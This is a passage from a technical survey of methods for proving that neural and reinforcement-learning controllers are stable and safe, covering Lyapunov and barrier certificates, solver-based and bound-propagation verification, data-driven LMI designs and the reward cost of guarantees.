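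For the scalar loop, a sector bound completes the proof. When $|x| \le 1$, the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ lies between 0.76 and 1, so each step multiplies the state by a number between 0.40 and 0.59 and reduces $V$ by at least 65 per cent. Together with the four short intervals and their mirror images, this proves convergence from every state between −2 and 2. For other plants with smooth closed loops, a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linearised loop, combined with a bound on the linearisation error, can replace the sector bound.

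Many papers accept a slightly weaker result. Chang and colleagues exclude a small ball around the target and argue that disturbances of that size are physically insignificant. $V$ falls outside the ball, so every trajectory in the certified region reaches the ball, but the proof does not show that the trajectory converges to the target. For a two-link robot, the ball's radius is 0.1 by their definition, which is a fifth of the radius up to which they verified the conditions (0.5).

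Li and colleagues instead allow a small tolerance. In one of their examples, the verifier has to prove that $V(x^+) \le 0.9\,V(x) + 10^{-6}$. If this holds along a trajectory, $V$ eventually stays below any level above $10^{-5}$.

### Satisfiability solvers

Chang and colleagues used dReal, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which checks whether any real numbers satisfy a given logical formula. In their continuous-time setting, a solution is a counterexample, meaning a state outside the small ball that has $V \le 0$ or $\dot V \ge 0$. If dReal returns no solution, none exists. If it returns one, the state may satisfy only a slightly altered formula, but such a false counterexample just adds one more training sample.

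Chang and colleagues used two-layer tanh networks as Lyapunov functions and almost always used linear controllers, which started from LQR. For an inverted pendulum, dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions up to a distance of 6 from the target. The certified region of attraction is the largest level set of $V$ inside that ball, and they report that it was three times as large as LQR's. They also applied the method to a vehicle following a circular path, the two-link robot, and a hovering ducted fan with six state variables.

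For the robot and the fan, the conditions were relaxed slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which weakens those two proofs. Yang and colleagues say others have reported errors and reproducibility problems with the method on systems with more than two state variables.

Researchers still use SMT solvers for small plants. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, added a network that learns the dynamics and again used an SMT solver to check the Lyapunov function. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used the SMT solver dReal to certify a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. This plant has three state variables.

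### Mixed-integer programs

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, trained a neural policy and a neural Lyapunov function together, and to their knowledge were the first to do so with a proof. They gave the policy, the Lyapunov function and the plant model leaky ReLU neurons, which output $w = \max(y, cy)$ for an input $y$ and a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ lies between $l < 0$ and $m > 0$, one binary variable $\beta$ describes the neuron exactly:

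$$w \ge y, \quad w \ge cy, \quad w \le cy + (1-c)\,m\beta, \quad w \le y - (1-c)\,l\,(1-\beta).$$

With $\beta = 1$ these inequalities give $w = y$, and with $\beta = 0$ they give $w = cy$. The violation of the Lyapunov condition is then a piecewise linear function of the state, and a mixed-integer solver can find its exact maximum over a box. The condition holds throughout the box if this maximum is zero. The violation is zero at the target, so the target needs no special treatment apart from the solver's numerical tolerance.

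The solver returns the worst violation, and Dai and colleagues used it in two ways. One method added the counterexamples to the training set. The other, direct minimisation, differentiated the maximum violation with respect to the weights and reduced it. On small boxes, the training-set method took 8 seconds for the pendulum, compared with 224 for direct minimisation, and the two took about equally long for a planar quadrotor with six state variables. For a full quadrotor with twelve, the training-set method had no result after five days, while direct minimisation took 66 hours on average. Dai and colleagues suspect that the training-set method overfitted to its counterexamples, but don't consider the comparison conclusive.

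In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor, the neural policy reached the target from 9,996 starting states and LQR from 8,078. LQR never succeeded where the neural policy failed. Dai and colleagues say LQR did worse partly because it does not account for the thrust limits.

The proofs apply to a neural model of each plant. For the full quadrotor, this model was rather inaccurate because a better one would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the original dynamics, $V$ sometimes rose, although the quadrotor still reached its target. The number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

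### Bound propagation and a smaller claim

Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with α,β-CROWN and ran this verifier only after training. During training, they searched for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, while keeping it inside the box. This search can miss violations, but it takes little compute. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) had already used gradient-based approximate checks in training, together with mixed-integer verification.

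Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required $V$ to fall throughout a box $B$, and then took the largest level set of $V$ inside $B$ as the certified region. But $V$ doesn't need to fall at states outside the certified region. Yang and colleagues therefore check that every state in $B$ satisfies

$$\big(V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ x^+ \in B\big) \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) \ge \rho.$$

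The states in $B$ with $V(x) < \rho$ then form an invariant set, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the target.

On the scalar loop with $V = x^2$ and $B$ from −5 to 5, the old condition fails because $V$ increases where $|x|$ exceeds 3.997. The new condition, with $\rho = 9$ and a small $\kappa$, certifies every state between −3 and 3. Bisecting on $\rho$ can then extend the region almost to its true limit. The certified set may also reach the edge of the box. For the two-state closed loop $x^+ = 0.9x$, Yang and colleagues take $V = \|x\|^2$ and a square box with sides of length 2. The old method certifies the inscribed disc, of area 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square, of area 4.

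For the planar quadrotor, gradient descent always found counterexamples during training when Yang and colleagues required $V$ to fall throughout their large box. With the new condition, the verifier completed the proof in 1.1 hours.

The method also extends to plants whose state the controller can't fully measure. A second network estimates the state, and the Lyapunov function depends on both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. The tests used a pendulum with only an angle sensor and a motor limited to a third of the maximum gravity torque, and a planar quadrotor that had to hold its height using six lidar rays.

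| Verifier | Plant | Variables | Region for which the conditions hold | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | Pendulum | 2 | radius 6 | 26, with training |
| SMT solver | Path following | 2 | radius 0.8 | 37, with training |
| SMT solver | Two-link robot | 4 | radius 0.5 | 6,458, with training |
| Mixed-integer program | Pendulum | 2 | all angles, speeds up to 5 | up to 3 hours, with training |
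| Mixed-integer program | Planar quadrotor | 6 | positions within 0.75, tilt within 90° | 1 day, with training |
| Bound propagation | Pendulum | 2 | plotted only | 33 seconds |
| Bound propagation | Planar quadrotor | 6 | plotted only | 1.1 hours |
| Bound propagation | Pendulum, angle sensor | 4 | plotted only | 94 seconds |
| Bound propagation | Planar quadrotor, lidar | 8 | plotted only | 8.9 hours |

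Chang and colleagues give no unit for their times, which are presumably in seconds. The times in the table can't be compared fairly because the tasks and computers differ and only some times include training. Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running α,β-CROWN on networks from the 2023 mixed-integer work. It took 129 seconds instead of 448 for a cart-pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for a small aircraft with six state variables. On the pendulum it was slightly slower, mostly because of its start-up time.

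The same work revealed that the earlier program had skipped parts of the box for the aircraft. The corrected program failed to verify that plant, which shows that a bug in the verification code can produce an unsupported "verified" result.

### Lyapunov functions that may rise for a few steps

These methods train the policy and the certificate together, but an engineer often already has a policy from reinforcement learning. As the plant of de Brusse and colleagues showed, the policy's value function, which estimates the future cost from each state, can rise along stable trajectories. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a trainable network to the value function and relax the decrease condition. Let $x_1, \dots, x_M$ be the next $M$ states after $x$. They require

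$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \sigma_i(x)\,V(x_i) < V(x), \qquad \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M \sigma_i(x) \ge 1,$$

with nonnegative weights $\sigma_i(x)$. If every $V(x_i)$ were at least $V(x)$, the left side would be too, so at least one of the next $M$ states must have a smaller $V$. In between, $V$ may rise. Long and colleagues prove that this is enough for asymptotic stability if the policy is Lipschitz continuous.

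For example, the gain $K_1$ from the section on certified training steps moves the state $(a, b)$ to $(3b, 0)$ and then to the target. The function $V = a^2 + b^2$ can grow ninefold in the first step, so it is not an ordinary Lyapunov function. With $M = 2$ and weights of 0.1 and 1.9, however, the left side of the relaxed condition is $0.45b^2$, which is below $V$ for every nonzero state. The function $a^2 + 10b^2$ is an ordinary Lyapunov function for this system, but the relaxed condition makes it unnecessary to find one.

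For the linear plant $x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k)$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, the optimal discounted policy is stable if the discount factor exceeds 1/3. An earlier one-step test, which adds a quadratic term to the value function, certifies stability only above 0.81. With two steps, the threshold falls to 0.62, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of steps $M$ increases.

Long and colleagues then tested certificates for trained policies on two swing-up tasks. The pendulum's motor could supply only a fifth of the maximum gravity torque, so the policy had to swing the pendulum back and forth to gain energy. With $M = 15$, certificates for three policies, including one trained with PPO, satisfied the condition at all 10,000 test states. On a cart-pole with $M = 20$, certificates for two policies satisfied the condition at all 1,000,000 test states, but the PPO policy failed to stabilise the cart-pole from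 some starting states.

These results are not proofs, because nothing bounds $V$ between the tested points, and a million points spread over four state variables are only as dense as a grid with about 32 points per axis. Long and colleagues also excluded a ball around the target, because policies from reinforcement learning often settle near the target rather than at it. They acknowledge that it is difficult to verify the policy, the certificate and the learned weights $\sigma_i$ together with existing tools.

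They did obtain proofs when they trained the policy and certificate jointly with fixed weights $\sigma_i$. The table shows the volumes of the regions that α,β-CROWN certified.

| Plant | $M = 1$ | $M = 2$ | $M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

With $M = 3$, the region more than doubled for the pendulum but grew by only about 10 per cent for the other two plants. Verification took longer because the program has to bound several future states. The certified region is also no longer invariant. A trajectory may leave it for a few steps before returning, so the engineer must check separately that those excursions are safe.

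### Neural barrier functions and training on bounds

The same loop can train a barrier function $h$ for safety. The loss penalises forbidden states where $h \ge 0$, permitted starting states where $h < 0$, and states in the safe set that violate the barrier condition. For a closed loop $\dot x = f_\pi(x)$, the verifier then has to prove that

$$h(x) < 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top f_\pi(x) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

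throughout a box, along with the conditions on the forbidden and starting states. A resting point inside the safe set causes no difficulty, because there $f_\pi = 0$ and the condition holds with a margin of $\alpha(h) > 0$. The tightest margins are usually at the boundary, and training can ask for some slack there. Li and colleagues note that switching the verifier from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually takes only a few changed lines of code.

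Because bound propagation is differentiable, networks can also be trained on the bounds themselves. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does this for plants with random disturbances. It divides the state space into cells, bounds the worst violation in each cell by interval bound propagation, and adds these bounds into one loss. A loss of zero proves that the conditions hold at every state in every cell, so no separate verification is needed after training.

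A reach-avoid certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the plant reaches a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. The function $V$ must be nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 on the starting states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe states. Its expected value must fall at each step taken from outside the goal and unsafe regions. If the plant enters the unsafe region before the goal with probability $p$, the expected value of $V$ when it first reaches either region is at least $p\beta$. That expected value can't exceed the starting value, which is at most 1, so $p \le 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 20$, the plant reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The certificate doesn't cover what happens after the plant reaches the goal, so it proves neither stability nor lasting safety.

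Kong and colleagues compared their method with an older one that trains on samples and verifies afterwards. On a noisy pendulum with a fixed controller, their method needed a fifth as many cells but took 423 seconds instead of 129. On a family of linear plants with noise proportional to the state, the older method ran out of memory at three state variables. The new method's time rose from 14 seconds for two variables to about 32 hours for five, the most it handled. For ten variables, they offer only a statistical guarantee.

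They also trained policies and certificates together for four plants with two or three state variables, each with a 95 per cent threshold. The most realistic was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took almost 23 hours and ended with 167,411 cells. All simulated trajectories succeeded on all four plants.

### Runs that end without a proof

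No theorem guarantees that the loop of training and verification will finish. Even on the planar quadrotor, Dai and colleagues' training-set method ran out of time in two of ten runs. Kong and colleagues prove that if a network satisfies their conditions strictly, fine enough cells will bring its loss to zero, but training may not find such a network, in which case their program stops at its computing limit. α,β-CROWN similarly returns "unknown" when its time runs out.

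As with the SDP tests, such a failure doesn't show whether the policy or the test is at fault, and a badly trained Lyapunov network is another possible cause. A counterexample is more informative than "unknown", but it rules out only that pair of policy and certificate. A different $V$ may still prove the policy stable.

Starting with a smaller claim makes total failure less likely. Chang and colleagues initialise the controller with LQR, which works close to the target. Dai and colleagues first train on a small box and then enlarge it. Yang and colleagues use bisection to lower $\rho$ until verification succeeds.

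A large number of state variables is harder to overcome. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 for a pendulum (two state variables) and by 4,096 for the full quadrotor (twelve), although a good verifier splits only the cells it needs to. Yang and colleagues describe their eight variables as moderate and say they have not yet handled observations such as camera images.

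The policy has no guarantee until the verifier succeeds, so an engineer who trains on a real plant needs a method that certifies every intermediate policy, such as the one by Gu and colleagues or the one by Barbara and colleagues.

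## Where the model and its error bound come from

All five approaches start from a model of the plant or from an uncertainty set (the models or disturbances for which the guarantee must hold), but engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they have neither.

| Where the guarantee sits | What the engineer must know about the plant | How the proof allows for errors in that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
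| Each action, with a Lyapunov function | The linear part of the dynamics, and the full state during operation | A norm bound on everything else |
| Each action, with a safe set | A full model, and an invariant set or a backup policy | Often not at all |
| Finished network | The linear part of the dynamics | Quadratic constraints on the rest |
| Each training step | The same, plus a first controller with a certificate | The same |
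| Architecture | A stabilising base controller, and a model that predicts the next measurement | A limit on the learned map's gain, set by the gain of the model error |
| Second network | Equations, or a network, that the verifier can bound | Only if the engineer adds an error bound to the model |

Training does not provide any of the bounds in the last column. A policy trained in a simulator has a kind of model, but Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) object in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* that sum-of-squares optimisation and SMT solvers typically need the dynamics as a formula, which rules out many modern robots. A simulator also comes with no bound on its own error.

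### A set of models from two measurements

Suppose that the engineer knows the scalar plant except for its growth factor $a$:

$$x(k+1) = a\,x(k) + u(k) + w(k), \qquad |w(k)| \le 0.1.$$

With no input, the state moves from 1 to 1.25. Noise changes the result by at most 0.1, so $a$ lies between 1.15 and 1.35. The policy $u = -kx$ multiplies the state by $a - k$, which must lie between −1 and 1 for every possible $a$. The largest $a$ requires $k > 0.35$ and the smallest requires $k < 2.15$.

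In a second measurement, again with no input, the state moves from 2 to 2.38, so $a$ is between 1.14 and 1.24. Only values from 1.15 to 1.24 fit both measurements, and the range of stabilising gains widens to between 0.24 and 2.15. The second measurement is more precise because the same noise is smaller relative to a larger state. Large states therefore give better data, but an unstable plant is also hardest to control there.

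A neural policy can also use this set. At a positive state $x$, if we ignore the noise, any input between $-2.15x$ and $-0.24x$ brings the state closer to zero for every $a$ in the set. A projection layer could keep the network's output between $-2.1x$ and $-0.3x$. Each step would then multiply $|x|$ by at most 0.95 and add at most 0.1, so $|x|$ would eventually stay below any level above 2.

### LMIs written in the measured data

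For linear plants with several state variables, De Persis and Tesi (2019), in *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, remove the unknown matrices $A$ and $B$ from the stability LMI. Let the columns of $X$, $U$ and $X_+$ hold the measured states, the inputs and the next states, so that $X_+ = AX + BU$ when there is no noise. If the rows of $X$ and $U$ together are linearly independent, every gain $K$ has a matrix $G$ with $XG = I$ and $UG = K$. Then

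$$X_+G = AXG + BUG = A + BK.$$

A weighted sum of measured next states therefore gives the closed-loop matrix. With $Q = GS$, where $S$ is the inverse Lyapunov matrix, the stability condition becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} XQ & X_+Q \\ (X_+Q)^\top & XQ \end{bmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad K = UQ(XQ)^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose the scalar plant moves from state 1 to 1.2 when the input is 0, and from state 1 to 2.2 when the input is 1. For $K = -0.8$, the entries of $G$ are 1.8 and −0.8, so the closed-loop factor is $1.8 \times 1.2 - 0.8 \times 2.2 = 0.4$.

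De Persis and Tesi tested a version of this LMI that also minimises a quadratic cost. On an unstable chemical reactor model with four state variables, the gain computed from 15 random samples matched the optimal model-based gain to within about $10^{-7}$. This match is expected because noise-free data that meet the rank condition also determine $A$ and $B$ exactly.

The method's guarantee is much weaker with noisy measurements. De Persis and Tesi give a condition under which the computed gain still stabilises the plant, but in their simulations it held only for noise of about $10^{-4}$. The algorithm itself consistently found stabilising gains at $10^{-2}$, and did so in more than half of the cases at $10^{-1}$. To check the condition, the engineer needs upper bounds on the noise and on the largest singular value of the unknown $A$. A variant that needs only the noise bound is more conservative.

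### All linear models that fit the data

Van Waarde, Camlibel and Mesbahi (2020), in *From noisy data to feedback controllers*, instead generalise the interval calculation. Their noise acts on the plant, so the data satisfy $X_+ = AX + BU + W$. They assume a known bound $WW^\top \preceq \Phi$ on the noise's total energy. Solving for $W$ and substituting gives

$$(X_+ - AX - BU)(X_+ - AX - BU)^\top \preceq \Phi.$$

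A pair $(A, B)$ satisfies this inequality exactly when some permitted noise could have produced the data. The inequality therefore describes the whole set of consistent linear models. We can write it as a quadratic form:

$$\begin{bmatrix} I & A & B \end{bmatrix} N \begin{bmatrix} I & A & B \end{bmatrix}^\top \succeq 0, \qquad N = \begin{bmatrix} I & X_+ \\ 0 & -X \\ 0 & -U \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \Phi & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} I & X_+ \\ 0 & -X \\ 0 & -U \end{bmatrix}^\top.$$

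The gain $K$ must stabilise every model in the set. It does if a single matrix $S \succ 0$ satisfies $S - (A+BK)S(A+BK)^\top \succ 0$ for all of them. This is another quadratic form in the same unknowns, with the matrix

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} S & 0 \\ 0 & -\begin{bmatrix} I \\ K \end{bmatrix} S \begin{bmatrix} I \\ K \end{bmatrix}^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

The problem is now to decide whether one quadratic inequality implies another, as in the S-procedure, but with a matrix in place of the vector. Van Waarde and colleagues prove a matrix S-lemma for this case. Under a mild condition that the engineer can check from the data, the implication holds if and only if there are numbers $\alpha \ge 0$ and $\beta > 0$ with

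$$M - \alpha N \succeq \begin{bmatrix} \beta I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The substitution $L = KS$ and a Schur complement turn this into an LMI whose size doesn't grow with the number of measurements. The test adds no conservatism beyond requiring one quadratic Lyapunov function to work for every model. In a scalar example with three noisy samples, it gave a stabilising gain where the condition of De Persis and Tesi had no solution.

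The noise bound can still add some conservatism. In the interval example, $|w| \le 0.1$ limits the total energy of two samples to 0.02. The energy bound alone allows $a$ from 1.143 to 1.261, a slightly larger set than the interval from 1.15 to 1.24. An uninformative measurement can enlarge the set further. If the plant also rests at zero for one step, that measurement adds no information about $a$ but raises the energy limit to 0.03, so the range widens to 1.128 to 1.276.

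More noise also makes the set larger. Van Waarde and colleagues used an unstable plant with three state variables to generate 100 data sets of 20 samples at each of six noise levels. They found a stabilising gain for all 100 data sets when the squared size of each noise sample was at most 0.5, and for 73 when it was at most 2.4.

They also designed controllers for a fighter aircraft with six state variables, using 750 samples. They scored each controller by its squared $H_2$ norm, which measures how strongly random disturbances affect a chosen output; the best possible value was 1.000. The data-based controller scored 1.007 with a noise standard deviation of 0.005, and 3.579 with 0.5. At a standard deviation of 1, the LMI had no solution.

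Recent work extends the method to other plants. *Data-Driven Stabilization of Continuous-Time LTI Systems from Noisy Input-Output Data* (2025) uses the matrix S-lemma when the engineer can't measure the full state, and *Data-driven stabilization of polynomial systems using density functions* (2025) treats polynomial plants with some known parameters. *Operator-based data embedding for data-driven control of continuous-time systems from noisy data* (2026) derives a necessary and sufficient LMI condition for continuous-time systems. These papers design conventional feedback laws rather than neural policies, and they keep the central assumption that the true noise lies within the stated bound.

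### Confidence intervals for nonlinear plants

A neural policy is most useful where the plant is nonlinear, and there a set of linear models may not contain the truth. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, split the dynamics $f$ into a known rough model and an unknown error, which they estimate with a Gaussian process. After $n$ measurements, it gives a mean prediction $\mu_n(x,u)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(x,u)$, which is small near measured points. They assume that

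$$\|f(x,u) - \mu_n(x,u)\| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(x,u)$$

holds for all states, inputs and $n$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The method needs a candidate Lyapunov function $V$. If $L_V$ is its Lipschitz constant, the next value of $V$ is at most $V(\mu_n) + L_V\beta_n\sigma_n$. The algorithm checks the decrease on a grid of states and adds a margin for the states in between:

$$V(\mu_n) + L_V\beta_n\sigma_n < V(x) - L\tau, \qquad L = L_V L_f(L_\pi + 1) + L_V.$$

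Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from any state to the grid, and $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the policy.

For the scalar plant $1.2x + u$ with the policy $u = -0.8x$ and $V = x^2$ on $|x| \le 1$, the constants are $L_V = 2$ and $L = 6.32$. With a prediction error of up to 0.05 and $\tau = 0.01$, the test succeeds for $|x|$ above 0.44. If more data reduce the maximum error to 0.01, it succeeds above about 0.31. The test always fails close to the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial policy that already stabilises the plant in a small region around the target, which also gives learning a safe place to start.

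The same intervals make exploration safe. If the certified region is $V(x) \le c$, the algorithm may try any input for which the upper bound on the next $V$ is at most $c$, because the current policy can bring the state back. In the scalar example with $c = 1$ and an error of 0.05, every input between −1.54 and 0.34 is safe at $x = 0.5$. An input of 0.3 raises $V$ from 0.25 to about 0.81, but the state stays in the region. The algorithm chooses the safe pair of state and input with the widest interval, drives the plant to that state with the current policy, and applies the input. It then updates the Gaussian process, the policy and the region. The certificates of Gu and colleagues don't cover such exploratory inputs.

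Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, this exploration never leaves the true region of attraction. The proof uses

$$\beta_n = B + 4s\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $s$ bounds the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ measures how much the data can reveal about the unknown error. The number $B$ bounds the error's norm in a function space that the engineer chooses with the Gaussian process. Functions with sharp changes have a large norm. Measurements alone can't establish $B$, since the dynamics could have a narrow spike between the measured states. So the engineer no longer has to bound the model error directly, but must still assume how smooth it is.

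They tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated pendulum with limited torque, using a policy with two layers of 32 ReLU neurons. In the rough model, the pendulum's mass was too small and there was no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell.

The theoretical intervals were so wide that Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed $\beta_n = 2$ instead. The theorem requires the decrease to hold with high probability at all states jointly, but with this value it does so only at each state separately. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can work, but the proof doesn't cover it. The grid also limits the method to plants with few state variables.

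*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* instead identifies the unknown nonlinear dynamics before training, using data collected in advance. It then trains and verifies a neural controller and a Lyapunov function. Its literature review describes an earlier method that links a learned model to SMT verification through a Lipschitz-based error bound, which has the same role as $\beta_n\sigma_n$.

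### Certificates learned from trajectories

Boffi and colleagues use trajectories instead of a model of the plant. They run a fixed closed loop from random starting states, then fit a function $V$ that decreases at the required rate, with some margin, along every trajectory. They bound the probability that $V$ will not decrease at that rate along a new trajectory.

A simplified version of the argument assumes that $V$ comes from a list of $N$ candidates. Call a candidate bad if it fails on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all trajectories. A bad candidate passes $n$ independent trajectories with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the probability that any bad candidate passes is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon n}$. This equals $\delta$ when

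$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If $V$ has $k$ parameters, each with a fixed number of digits, $\ln N$ is proportional to $k$. With 100 two-digit parameters and 50,000 trajectories, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.9 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. Boffi and colleagues prove that the failure probability also falls as $k/n$ for continuous parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

Their largest test used a simulated four-legged robot that recovers from a random push under a hand-tuned controller. They trained the certificate on 50,000 trajectories and tested it on 10,000 others. In the median trial, they could say with 99 per cent confidence that the certificate fails on at most 1.11 per cent of trajectories. This bound applies only to pushes from the same distribution, and the failure rate could be much higher if the robot receives harder pushes in practice.

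A small fraction of failures can also spread over a wide region. In a two-dimensional unit ball, a ball with 1 per cent of the volume has a radius of 0.1. In twelve dimensions its radius is 0.68. Boffi and colleagues convert the fraction into a guarantee for individual states, using the fact that every state has a non-violating state within this radius. If nearby trajectories stay close together, $V$ must then decrease, at a slightly slower rate, everywhere except in a ball around the target. In the simplest case, halving the radius of the ball around the target takes $4^p$ times as many trajectories for $p$ state variables, which is 16 times as many for a pendulum and almost 17 million times as many for a full quadrotor.

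The condition on nearby trajectories, called incremental stability, is stronger than ordinary stability, so the conversion assumes much of what an engineer would want a certificate to prove. The bound on the fraction of failures requires only that trajectories stay in a bounded set.

In *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that tens of thousands of trajectories realistically have to come from a simulator. They therefore train against an adversary that represents model error by adding any term of size up to $\varepsilon\|x\|$ to the simulated $\dot x$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of the error. They prove that this robustness requires little extra data if the original loop is stable enough to absorb the error. The size of $\varepsilon$ must be limited because adding $\varepsilon x$ to $\dot x = -\rho x$ makes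 the loop diverge when $\varepsilon > \rho$.

In a test with 1,000 damped pendulum trajectories, Zhang and colleagues trained one certificate with an approximate adversary and one without. When they raised the pendulum's mass and length by 10 per cent, the certificate trained without the adversary failed on every new test trajectory at the decay rate used in training, while the one trained with it succeeded on all of them. The method makes a certificate tolerant of model error but doesn't measure that error, so the engineer still has to choose $\varepsilon$.

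These certificates are for a fixed controller. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (2026) also trains the policy. It alternates between updating a Lyapunov function and a neural policy until a stability condition holds on a finite number of finite-length trajectories. The method requires about as much knowledge of the plant as ordinary reinforcement learning, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

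### Evidence against an assumed bound

Data can refute an assumed noise bound. Suppose that in a third measurement, the scalar plant's state moves from 1 to 1.40 with no input. Then $a$ must be between 1.30 and 1.50, and no value fits all three measurements. Either the noise sometimes exceeds 0.1 or the plant isn't linear with a constant $a$. If the plant is linear, the smallest noise bound that fits the data is 0.14, with $a = 1.26$, but the data give no upper limit on the noise.

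A wrong bound can also go unnoticed. Suppose the true $a$ is 1.30 and the noise was −0.05 in the first measurement and −0.22 in the second. The plant then produces the original data, 1.25 and 2.38, so the calculation again gives the range 1.15 to 1.24, which excludes the true value. A gain of 0.27 passes the stability test, but the real state grows by 3 per cent per step.

A looser bound would have prevented this. With $|w| \le 0.25$, the range becomes 1.065 to 1.315, which includes the true value and rules out the gain of 0.27. This restricts the choice of gain only slightly, since gains from 0.315 to 2.065 remain available. In other problems, a looser bound can worsen performance more. For the aircraft at a noise standard deviation of 0.5, van Waarde and colleagues compared two valid energy bounds, one about 11 per cent looser than the other. The looser bound worsened the score from 2.706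 to 3.579. They could confirm that both bounds were valid because they had generated the noise themselves. On a real plant, the engineer has to rely on sensor specifications, physical limits or separate experiments.

A Gaussian process's error bound is in doubt when a new measurement falls outside the predicted interval by more than the measurement noise can explain. If the intervals are supposed to hold jointly with high probability, a single clear miss is strong evidence against the assumed $B$. With $\beta_n = 2$ and Gaussian errors, about 5 per cent of measurements would normally miss, so the engineer has to count misses on fresh data. For a certificate with a claimed failure rate of 1.11 per cent, 30 failures in 1,000 new trajectories would show that the claim no longer holds, probably because the plant or the starting states have changed.

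The certificate also predicts how the loop should behave, so a monitor can check each step during operation. With the gain of 0.27, the assumed set allows a state $x > 0$ to move to at most $0.97x + 0.1$. The real plant moves it to $1.03x$ when there is no noise. This is within the limit at $x = 1$, and the monitor detects the error only once $x$ exceeds about 1.67. The engineer then needs another controller that can still bring the state back.

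## What the guarantee costs and when it holds

None of the papers discussed so far tested all five approaches on the same plant, and results from different papers are hard to compare because the plants, rewards and training budgets differ. The best evidence comes from experiments that compared two approaches, or a certified and an uncertified policy, under the same conditions.

### How much reward a certified policy gives up

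The reward lost to a guarantee is the gap between the best policy overall and the best policy that the guarantee allows. Experiments measure the gap between the policies that training found with and without the guarantee, which can be quite different. In Donti and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, adding the projection layer raised the planner's cost from 2.5 to 11.0, but PPO's only from 7.7 to 8.3. PPO was far from 2.5 even without the layer, so it had less performance to lose. A small measured loss can therefore mean either that the guarantee sacrifices little reward or that the optimiser is weak.

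Junnarkar and colleagues also trained two networks without certificates. One had the same recurrent architecture as the certified network, so comparing those two measures the effect of the constraint. The other was an ordinary feedforward network, which shows the effect of the architecture. The feedforward network did best on the flexible rod, where the constraint reduced reward only slightly. They suggest that the recurrent network is harder to train or performs worse because it has no biases. The comparison is weaker because the certified network trained with a fifth of the others' learning rate and because episodes lasted only two seconds, which left little time for instability to reduce reward.

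The same paper comes close to comparing certification at every training step with certification of only the finished network. The version with a penalty only has to pass one check, at the end of training. It matched projection on the pendulum but not on the rod. It also needed several attempts, since Junnarkar and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.01 to 10 on the pendulum and kept the smallest for which the final controller passed.

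A guarantee can also make training easier. Barbara and colleagues ran a linear test in which the optimal controller is nearly unstable, and found that the residual policies were very sensitive to the learning rate. With a slightly smaller rate, these policies hardly improved on the base controller, and with a larger one, their cost fluctuated more and ended higher. They attribute this to the optimum lying near the edge of the stabilising set, which an unconstrained search repeatedly crosses. The Youla policies cannot leave that set. Gu and colleagues likewise found that their projected controllers earned more reward than the unprojected ones on three plants.

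Some of the loss comes from the safety requirement itself, whatever method enforces it. In the unicycle test of Yun and colleagues, the reference swings 2.5 metres to each side, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres. Over complete cycles, even a vehicle that follows the reference perfectly up to the limit has a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres. The certified policy's error was 0.53 metres, so at most a third of it was avoidable. SAC with a small penalty had the same error, but the penalty did little to stop it from following the reference past the limit, so its error must have come mostly from training. Its error also varied much more between runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.96 metres, compared with 0.52 to 0.54 for the certified policy.

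Adding two side walls to the quadrotor test raised the certified policy's position error from 0.59 to 0.74 metres and its velocity error from 0.78 to 1.72 metres per second. Much of this increase was probably unavoidable too, because the loop has a radius of 1.5 metres and the walls stand one metre either side of its centre.

### How a semidefinite program grows

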